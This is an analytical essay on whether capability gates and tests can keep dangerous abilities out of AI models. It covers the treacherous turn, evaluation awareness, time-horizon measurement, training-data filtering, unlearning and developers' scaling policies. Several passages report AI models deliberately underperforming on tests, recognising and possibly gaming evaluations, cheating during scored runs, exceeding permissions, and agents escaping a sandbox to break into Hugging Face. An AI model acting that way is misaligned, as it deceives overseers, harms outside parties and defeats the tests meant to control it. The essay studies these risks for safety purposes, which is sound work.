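In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument against trusting good results from early tests. He imagined an AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. While it is weak, it cooperates to avoid being switched off, and it may cooperate more convincingly as it grows more intelligent. Once it is strong enough to win a conflict, it stops cooperating. Bostrom called this the *treacherous turn*. If he is right, a system's good behavior while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave when it is strong, because systems with good and bad goals would behave alike in early tests.

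Gates mostly test what a model can do rather than how it behaves, but the argument applies to both. A capability test works only if the model tries, and a model that can predict what a high score will lead to may have a reason not to try.

*Safe Baby AGI* replies that an early system cannot yet hide how clever it is. This reply itself assumes an order of capabilities, in which the ability to deceive testers comes later than the abilities the early gates are meant to catch.

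Some evidence suggests that models try to hide their abilities quite early. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., Apollo Research, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in arithmetic fell from 99 to 34 per cent when the model read that high scores would lead its developers to remove that skill. This was long before any model completed the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. The researchers could easily spot the deception because they could compare the two scores.

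Models of that period were also fairly good at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, and people would have done so 92 per cent of the time. However, even the most capable model in Google DeepMind's 2025 study failed most of the stealth challenges.

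These results suggest that models try to deceive testers before they can do it well, which gives developers a period in which they can catch clumsy attempts. Neither Bostrom nor *Safe Baby AGI*, in its reply, emphasises this period. But it may be short, and a developer could waste it by training a model until the clumsy attempts disappear, without finding out whether the model had become honest or only more careful.

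Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, but they cannot check steps the model doesn't write down. The researchers behind the estimate had earlier predicted that horizons without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028, but Astra was probably well past that in 2026.

Good conduct in tests is still some evidence of good conduct elsewhere. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards, and Astra in none. Astra's score could mean that it has learned to respect limits or that it has become better at recognising such tests.

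Many varied tests can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of recognising each test and misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise one. Its chance of behaving well in all of 50 independent tests is about 0.5 per cent (0.9 to the 50th power). But a more cautious model would behave well whenever it was in doubt, and could pass all 50.

### How far apart the tests can be

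A good test is useful only if someone runs it in time. If a warning sign appears the day after a test, the developer will not see it until the next test, and will then need time to check the result, decide what to do and do it. A gate is reliable only if the warning sign appears before the danger by more than the interval between tests plus this response time.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set this interval partly by *effective compute*, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better training methods. It required tests after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of training, and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. A 2024 revision kept the factor of four but replaced the three-month interval with a threshold of six months' worth of such improvements. The version in force since February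 2026 is built around periodic Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models.

If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a fourfold rise would take about seven months. That may be too long if models move quickly from showing the warning sign to being dangerous.

Suppose a developer's warning sign is a model completing tasks that take a human expert four hours, and the danger begins with 16-hour tasks. Models are often several times faster than the expert. Going from four hours to 16 takes two doublings, so the warning comes two doubling times before the danger. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks that models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A more recent figure is four months, and in January 2026 METR estimated 89 days for the period since 2024.

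Suppose the developer tests every three months and needs three and a half months to respond, including two weeks to run and check the test.

| Doubling time | Lead of the warning sign | Time to spare in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 7½ months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 1½ months |
| 89 days | about 6 months | none, about three weeks too late |

The worst case is that a warning sign appears just after a test. If the sign is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, the developer in the last row would be in time in about 78 per cent of cases. That success rate may be acceptable for a plan to delay a danger, but not for one meant to prevent a catastrophe.

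The fourfold rule would do worse if it were the only rule. If horizons doubled every four months, they would double nearly twice in the seven months between tests. That would use up almost the entire lead and leave the developer about a month to respond.

The calculation also assumes steady progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work inside the company, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimates scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). If time horizons also grew 1.9 times as fast, an eight-month lead would shrink to about four months.

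METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. A testing rule based on raw computation would therefore have kept tests as far apart as before, while models improved nearly twice as much between tests. One based on effective compute would have brought tests closer together, but only if staff had correctly estimated the gains from better methods.

Testing each finished model would shorten the interval. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, in August to September and in September to October 2026. Outsiders usually test later and less completely. METR says its published list should not be taken as a complete record of the most capable models. A mid-2026 copy of the list had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

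### Where the measurements run out

Time horizons have become hard to measure at the level where the hypothetical danger begins. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Nine months later, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

One reason is that there are few long tasks. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). If a model succeeds on half of 31 tasks, the 95 per cent interval for its true success rate is still roughly 32 to 68 per cent. Running each task several times does not help much, because the main uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on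 another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore always complete some two-hour tasks and always fail others, and a dangerous task might be one that it always completes.

Cheating by the model adds much more uncertainty. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The lower figure is below the 16-hour mark and the higher one is far above it. They are more than four doublings apart, which is twice the distance between the warning sign and the danger.

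The results also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models became too capable for the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

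A developer may therefore know how fast models are improving more accurately than how capable a given model is now. Suppose a model appears to have a four-hour time horizon, but its true horizon is 2.3 times as long, or about nine hours. If horizons double every four months and the dangerous level is 16 hours, the model is a little over three months from that level instead of eight.

Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the systems. Outside that range, which is where the marks at 4 and 16 hours fall, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of length. But if a developer had chosen two-minute tasks as the warning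 sign for a danger at 30 minutes, the same calculation would have given a lead of nearly 16 months at a doubling time of four months, even though a small improvement could have taken a system most of the way from 2 to 30 minutes.

METR has since tried to extend the scale with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November. Its full title includes the warning that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

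Results from real work differ again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. By this measure, OpenAI's agents had not clearly reached the four-hour mark, although even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks was far above it.

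In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. This is a fair objection to using time horizons to predict when AI will replace researchers. It applies less to network attacks, where success is often as easy to check as in a benchmark, although real networks have defenders. A developer has to choose a measure that resembles the danger being assessed, because a model can be at different stages for different kinds of work.

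A dispute about Anthropic shows that it can be uncertain which stage a model has reached, even with unusually good access. The company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's best estimate for October was that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold already appeared to have been crossed.

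The range includes values above and below two, so the estimate can't show whether the threshold was crossed. METR also attributed only about 80 per cent of the extra speed to AI. If the contributions add up, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8, just under the threshold. Anthropic could also have been right in August and wrong by October, since new models finished training in between. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

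### What better testing can add

Developers can allow for errors of this size by setting the mark lower. If the warning sign were two-hour tasks instead of four-hour ones, it would come one doubling earlier. With a doubling time of four months, that would extend the lead from eight months to twelve. But the gate would also stop models earlier, including some that would have been harmless.

Using several elicitation methods also makes testers less likely to miss a capability. If each method reveals a given capability 60 per cent of the time, three methods that fail for unrelated reasons would all miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. Repeating one method three times may still miss it 40 per cent of the time, because each attempt can fail for the same reason, as with the image models that never responded to ordinary descriptions. So adding fine-tuning, different tools or more time is usually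 better than running the same prompt again.

Testing checkpoints during training lets a developer learn sooner which stage a model has reached. A developer cannot run a two-week test on every checkpoint, but can run a short automatic test each day and the full test when the scores change. The short tests should score the parts of a task separately, because a model can improve on some parts without raising its overall score.

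Park and colleagues found something similar in their image models. When they plotted a model's success on colour against its success on size, the curve turned suddenly at the moment the model learned to handle the two independently. The model's overall error and accuracy did not reveal that moment. This kind of monitoring requires no access to the model's internals, but someone has to know which concepts to plot.

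*Developmental interpretability*, the study of how a model's internal structure changes during training, may help when nobody knows which measurement to track. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied a small two-layer language model. At successive checkpoints, they estimated how freely its weights could change without making its predictions worse. These estimates divided training into distinct periods, and the shifts between periods coincided with changes in the model's internal structure and behaviour.

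A developer could use such a measure to decide when to run a full test, instead of waiting for a fixed date. The measure would not identify the new capability, and it might not give a clear signal in a frontier model, where many skills may be developing at once. The learning-curve method of Liu and colleagues cannot make up for these limits, since it works only for skills that a model already has. Testers who want to recognise a dangerous capability from a model's internals would first need a model that has it. They could then check whether the same internal signs appear in the next model before ordinary prompts bring the capability out.

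## Whether withholding a prerequisite keeps a dangerous capability out

A developer who knows which capability to withhold and can reliably test for it must still train a useful model without teaching that capability by accident. The model must also not gain it later from its users or tools. These are the fourth and fifth premises of the argument for gating. In the experiments that come closest to testing them, researchers remove a subject from a model's training and then try to bring the knowledge back.

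These experiments usually remove the hazardous subject itself, or a harmless stand-in such as medicine, whereas gating would remove something simpler that leads to the hazard. The experiments can therefore show whether training can leave something out and how long it stays out, but not that a harder capability stays away when an easier one is missing.

### Deleting a subject from the training text

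O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of the training data in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They listed terms that suggested a document was hazardous and flagged every document that contained two or more. Their strict filter deleted every flagged document, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. In a looser version, a small language model checked the documents flagged for the final phase and cleared nearly half of them for use. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

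The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-choice questions about facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version of the test, the team scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension outside biology.

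Anthropic published a weaker result in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models whose size they gave only as "medium". Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop on ordinary tests. Since guessing gets 25 per cent, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The two teams may have differed in how much they were willing to delete. O'Brien's team preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. Anthropic's team reported a setting that left ordinary abilities intact, because they had found that harsher filtering mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology.

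The Anthropic study also shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on the text it lets through. The team compared six ways of recognising hazardous text, and asking a large language model to flag it was the most accurate on specially written examples. But when the team added this method as a second step to the filter it eventually chose, the trained model did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. The written examples may have been too different from real documents.

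Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a hazardous passage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

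Rathi and Radford also worked out how much training an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, it needed one 7,000th of the computation spent on the filtered model, compared with about one 30th when they deleted whole documents. The figure of 7,000 probably overstates the loss of ability, because it measures how well the model predicts the words it was not trained to predict. But filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for its use on larger ones.

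Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous capability from a few examples that the filter misses. At full scale, even a good filter misses many. If one in every thousand tokens in a 15-trillion-token training set is hazardous, and the filter catches 98 per cent of those, 300 million hazardous tokens remain.

Outsiders know little about how AI companies filter training data. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). According to the same article, OpenAI wrote that it had removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training text of a model whose weights it released in 2025. Not every developer filters for specific hazards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)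 describes filters for personal data and sexually explicit content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

### Bringing the knowledge back by further training

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on what its developer left out. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the added safeguards.

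But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and it used about one 1,800th as much text as the models' original training. O'Brien's team concedes that an attacker who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. The team expects good text to be harder to obtain, since WMDP's makers spent more than $200,000 on their data and questions even though these are fairly harmless. That difficulty might stop an individual but would not stop a state.

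A developer might prefer to train on everything and remove the hazardous knowledge afterwards, which researchers call *unlearning*. A leading method, RMU, trains the finished model until its internal activity on the hazardous subject is nearly random, while preserving its activity on other subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared RMU with filtering in models with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They removed biology in several ways, then measured how much biology text each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

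| How they removed biology | Further training needed | Biology tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 steps | 13 million |
| Deleting biology articles | 325 steps | 85 million |
| Also deleting medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 steps | 92 million |
| Confining biology to a removable part | 350 steps | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology. A model trained on filtered text therefore had to read about two thirds of that amount, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. A model that had undergone unlearning needed less than a tenth.

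The two filters also provide a rough test of whether biology depends on chemistry and medicine. The model that had missed all three subjects needed only 25 more steps to learn biology than the model that had missed biology alone, or about 8 per cent more. If biology depended heavily on the other two, the difference should have been much larger. Part of it may also be due to the biology contained in Wikipedia's chemistry and medicine articles. In this case, withholding the neighbouring subjects as well would have delayed the model's learning of biology very little.

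Other research confirms that unlearning is fragile. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed. The survey reports that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as training a model to refuse requests does. Similarly, Park's image models could already draw small blue circles before ordinary descriptions produced any.

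Unlearning can also damage knowledge that a developer wants to keep. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the usual checks cover subjects far from the deleted one, so a model can lose safe, closely related knowledge while its general score stays high. To detect such losses, the paper adds expert-level questions on safe topics close to the hazardous ones.

When a model fails a gate, it is therefore better to retrain from an earlier checkpoint than to use unlearning, which takes less compute but would probably leave the model with most of what it had learned.

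### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering fails when it misses hazardous text, and it discards harmless text when it is too strict. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98 per cent of its targets, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. One way around this is to train the model on all the text and control where in the network it stores what it learns.

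In ordinary training, each text slightly adjusts weights throughout the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to limit those adjustments to a region chosen according to the text. A developer can direct what the model learns from hazardous text to one region, then delete that region after training.

Shilov and colleagues reserved a few per cent of each layer for biology. Training on text labelled as biology adjusted only the reserved part. For some of the other text, they switched that part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. All remaining text, including any biology the labels had missed, could adjust the whole network. An earlier test on children's stories in English and Spanish suggests that what the network learned from the missed biology would mostly go to the reserved part. That test aimed to remove Spanish but left 144 million Spanish tokens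 unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much from those tokens as an ordinary model learns from about one million. The researchers suggest that once a region specialises in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly adjusts that region.

The method used about 5 to 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability. In the Wikipedia experiment, it removed more biology than either filter and resisted further training as well as the stricter filter did. But Shilov's models were tiny by current standards, and the team measured only how well the models predicted text.

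In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models of 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. They tested it with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the uncommon programming language Lisp. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering would have. A developer could then give virologists a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. Offering five such versions by filtering would require training five models.

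GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when the researchers labelled only half of the text. The GRAM model predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering, so GRAM removed more. The researchers tested relearning only mildly, with about half a million tokens, and they don't know how the later stages of training would affect the separation.

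Storing dangerous knowledge in a removable part of a network weakens one guarantee of developmental gating, that someone who steals the model doesn't get that knowledge. A filtered model keeps this guarantee, but the complete network has the knowledge until someone deletes or switches off the removable part, so a thief who copies the network before then gets the knowledge too.

### Working out what the developer withheld

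A filter that removes all text stating the hazardous knowledge may still leave text that implies it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can use such hints. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on distances between known cities and an unnamed one. The model could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning, and could answer further questions about it. In another, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could tell whether the coin was biased.

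Distances to three known places are usually enough to fix a location. But the result of a laboratory experiment, like many specialist facts, may not follow from anything else in print, and if it doesn't, a model can't infer it. *Connecting the Dots* also found this kind of inference unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

The later filtering experiments check this indirectly. Their training text still included much ordinary science, which must have contained some hints, yet O'Brien's filtered models scored at chance on the harder version of the test. But models with 6.9 billion weights may be too small to make the connections that a frontier model could make.

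Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments suggest that a model can learn from text it isn't trained to predict. In one version of their filter, the model could read medical words as context but was never trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced the words. The model that had seen only blanks needed about four times as much medical text to catch up, perhaps because the first model had learned a good deal from reading the words as context. The second model may also have needed the extra text to learn unfamiliar vocabulary. Rathi and Radford also note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the occasional quotations in them.

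### What users can add after the last gate

The simplest way to get around a fact missing from a model's training is to supply it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract along with each question. An AI system with a search tool could find such text itself.

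The test was meant to be easy, since a person without expertise could find each answer in the abstract. It shows that a prompt can supply a missing fact. Replacing years of specialist training might take far more text, and the model would have to combine it correctly. Rathi and Radford still expect that a more capable model might learn a withheld capability from a few examples found through search.

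O'Brien's team argues that a search tool adds little danger in such cases, because a person could use the same tool without the model. This argument is reasonable when the threat is a person looking for instructions, but less reassuring when the system acts alone, because then no person has to find or understand the information.

Another safeguard, *circuit breaking*, helped against supplied text. It trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity whenever it handles the forbidden subject. Models with this safeguard failed the questions even when the supplied text contained the answers, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But none of the models were protected against an attacker who both trained them further and supplied the text.

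Users can also improve what a model does with the knowledge it has. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five kinds of improvement:

- giving the model tools, such as a web browser
- better prompts
- *scaffolding*, or software that organises the model's work on a long task
- producing many answers and choosing the best
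- using models to generate more training data.

"AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" reviews techniques applied after a model's initial training and estimates how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain as each one. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

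One such improvement can therefore exceed the fourfold growth in effective compute after which Anthropic's first policy required new tests. The estimates come from a 2023 review of published results and vary by task. Since then, reasoning at length before answering has become standard in leading models. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's time horizon without written reasoning and those of leading models that can use it suggests the gains remain large.

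More computation at answering time can make up for weak general skills, because a model that plans badly may still succeed if it can check its work and try again. But it can't supply an experimental result that the model has never seen and cannot infer. Withholding planning skill is therefore easier to get around with extra computation than withholding specialist facts.

Several models working together may also have capabilities that each lacks. In the earlier example of a network attack, one model might be unable to find software flaws or write persuasively, while another might be unable to write exploits or build a fake login page. Each lacks a cut set, so neither can carry out the attack alone, but together they have all four skills. A developer who gives different GRAM modules to different users has the same problem, since the users can pass results from one version to another. None of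 these experiments tested such cooperation.

If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can limit tools, refuse further training and monitor for misuse. Rathi and Radford expect filtering to make monitoring easier, because a model that lacks knowledge of a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives monitoring software more to detect. None of these controls applies to weights that someone has downloaded or stolen.

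### Specialist facts and general skills

The experiments suggest that a developer can withhold specialist facts much more easily than general skills. O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that a precise scientific fact appears in only a small part of the training text, so deleting that part removes the fact. They contrast such facts with *propensities*, tendencies such as writing toxic language or trying to comply with harmful requests. Earlier researchers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and their models sometimes resisted misuse less well than models trained on unfiltered text.

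Planning and reasoning probably resemble propensities in this respect, because a model can learn them from almost any kind of text. Programming appears in manuals, forum posts and scientific papers as well as in code. Rathi and Radford note that their filter finds text related to medical knowledge, which isn't always the text that gives a model medical capability. Some passages that contribute to that capability may not mention medicine.

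Roland and colleagues came closest to removing a general skill when they removed Lisp, but their model kept other programming languages, which share most of Lisp's basic ideas. Their cybersecurity module likewise held what the model had learned from security research papers, while what it had learned from ordinary program code stayed in the main network. If Mythos Preview's attack skills came from general progress, as Anthropic reported, removing security papers would probably not have prevented those skills. Roland's team acknowledges that when a harmful capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them.

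Even a narrow subject overlaps with the rest of the training data. In an early test of GRAM on children's stories, a model trained without any stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model did about 65 per cent of the way through training. Most of what it needed was ordinary English. The same probably applies to attack software, since writing it mostly takes ordinary programming.

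Filtering is therefore most promising where people are held back by a lack of rare knowledge, as with biological weapons, although even there a model might need practical skills that these tests don't measure. Both Anthropic's filtering study and Rathi and Radford suggest also using it against scheming, by removing text about deception, safety tests and monitoring. A model might then have less information about how its developers monitor it. But Google DeepMind's tests showed that a line in a prompt can supply much of that information, and the model would still be able to reason about other people's plans.

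Leaving out specialist facts takes little computation and hardly affects a model's scores on ordinary tests, but it makes the model less useful to some of the people who most need those facts. Vaccine developers, for example, need some of the same knowledge that is used to make biological weapons. A developer can reduce this problem by giving trusted users a separate version of the model, or a database that the model can consult for them.

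None of these teams tried to remove programming or planning from a model, so their results don't show how much less useful a model would be without them. The loss would almost certainly be far greater than in their experiments, because developers sell models largely for such skills. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, harsher filters reduced performance in every subject. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which concerns low-quality text rather than hazards, found that sufficiently large models can learn something useful from very noisy data. Developers who are running short of text will therefore be reluctant, for commercial reasons, to delete much of it.

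### Teaching the hazardous material last

A developer could also postpone a subject instead of leaving it out. The proposal for model raising included no test of its planned order, but Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with *branching*, a simple form of ordered training. They first trained a model of 800 million weights on general text that excluded the four sensitive subjects, then made separate versions of it, each trained further on one of those subjects.

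These versions did about as well as models trained with the same subject mixed in from the start. This is useful for gating because a developer can finish and test a general model before deciding whether to add a risky subject. Rathi and Radford likewise found that a developer could add medicine back to a filtered model fairly efficiently, though they expect this to remain expensive for an attacker. But Roland's team used only about 40 million tokens per subject, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. Earlier research they cite found that adding a subject late can damage what a model already knows.

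The order of training also has a limited effect, because subjects are easy to add late. A model that sees no virology until the last stage can still learn it, so withholding the subject only delays the knowledge until someone supplies the text.

Branching had two stages, with no test between them that could have stopped the second. Roland's team measured how well the models predicted text about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, but did not test whether they could do anything dangerous in those fields. None of the experiments described here put a model through a series of tests that could have halted its development and then checked whether it still lacked a dangerous capability.

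## What capability gates at AI developers have prevented and what they have delayed

The closest thing to such a trial is the record of AI developers' own safety policies, which since 2023 have tied safeguards and pauses to capability thresholds. A policy *prevents* a dangerous capability, as developmental gating is supposed to, if none of the developer's models ever acquires it. It *delays* the capability if a model acquires it later than it otherwise would have. It only *restricts* the capability if a model has it but the developer limits who can use it or what the model can access.

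### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

Karnofsky calls these policies *if-then commitments* in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must delay release or development until certain safeguards are in place. His example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may not release or even store the model until users reliably fail to get such help from it and terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights. The commitment allows the developer to have a model with this capability once those safeguards are in place.

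OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels of danger, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cyber attack if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a broad goal.

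The written rules in OpenAI's original framework were stricter. The Carnegie primer quotes one that allowed further development only of models that scored High or lower with safeguards in place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, says that the new text isn't much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

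Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its version of July, has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones
- having enough access and cunning to sabotage important work, such as the training of later models
- automating AI research, or speeding it up dramatically.

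For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do itself and a stricter standard for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet the stricter standard alone, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this has not yet happened.

Anthropic used to promise more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to release or store a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place, though it could use interim measures when it could not introduce those safeguards at once. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay development only for models that cross the threshold for automating AI research, and only if it clearly leads its competitors or has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can contain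 catastrophic risk. The ability to help design a new biological weapon would therefore not trigger a promised delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. Under the 2024 version of its policy that the Carnegie Endowment primer describes, the company would pause release or development, or add protections, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. It decided case by case which safeguards each level needed.

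Most of these thresholds mark the danger itself, not an earlier prerequisite. Anthropic once had a threshold closer to a prerequisite, for a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help. In October 2024, it turned this threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would prompt more tests and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require those safeguards. The company had concluded that the ability, at the level it first chose, didn't call for them, which implies that a gate there would have held models back needlessly.

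Anthropic also stopped promising to define the tests for each new level of danger before its models reached the previous one. It explained in March 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is one developer's opinion, not an experimental result, but it comes from people who had spent eighteen months trying to define such levels.

### From High to Critical in seven months

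In February 2026, OpenAI for the first time treated a model it was releasing as having High capability in cyber attack. It released the model with added safeguards, so the threshold restricted how the capability could be used. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview more tightly in April by withholding it from general release. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's July policy concerns cyber attack, and no such threshold appears in the list of changes since February, so the company seems to have restricted the model on its own judgement. The restriction limited the number of possible attackers and gave some defenders a head start. But Anthropic already had the capability, which it says arose as a by-product of general progress.

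Restrictions on released models don't prevent harm from models still inside the company. In July, OpenAI was running its agents on *ExploitGym*, the test of exploit writing, when they escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The harm came before any decision about release, during the kind of capability test that gates depend on, in which testers have to let a model attack something to learn how well it attacks.

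OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but they were evidently not in place for the test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also acknowledges that the company's monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools.

OpenAI responded by pausing much of its research. It stopped its leading models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it had restored safer ways to do so. For two weeks it halted reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computation as the work it monitors. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI said the cost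 and delay to its research were great. The pauses delayed whatever its models would have learned in that time, but both an accident and a threshold had triggered them.

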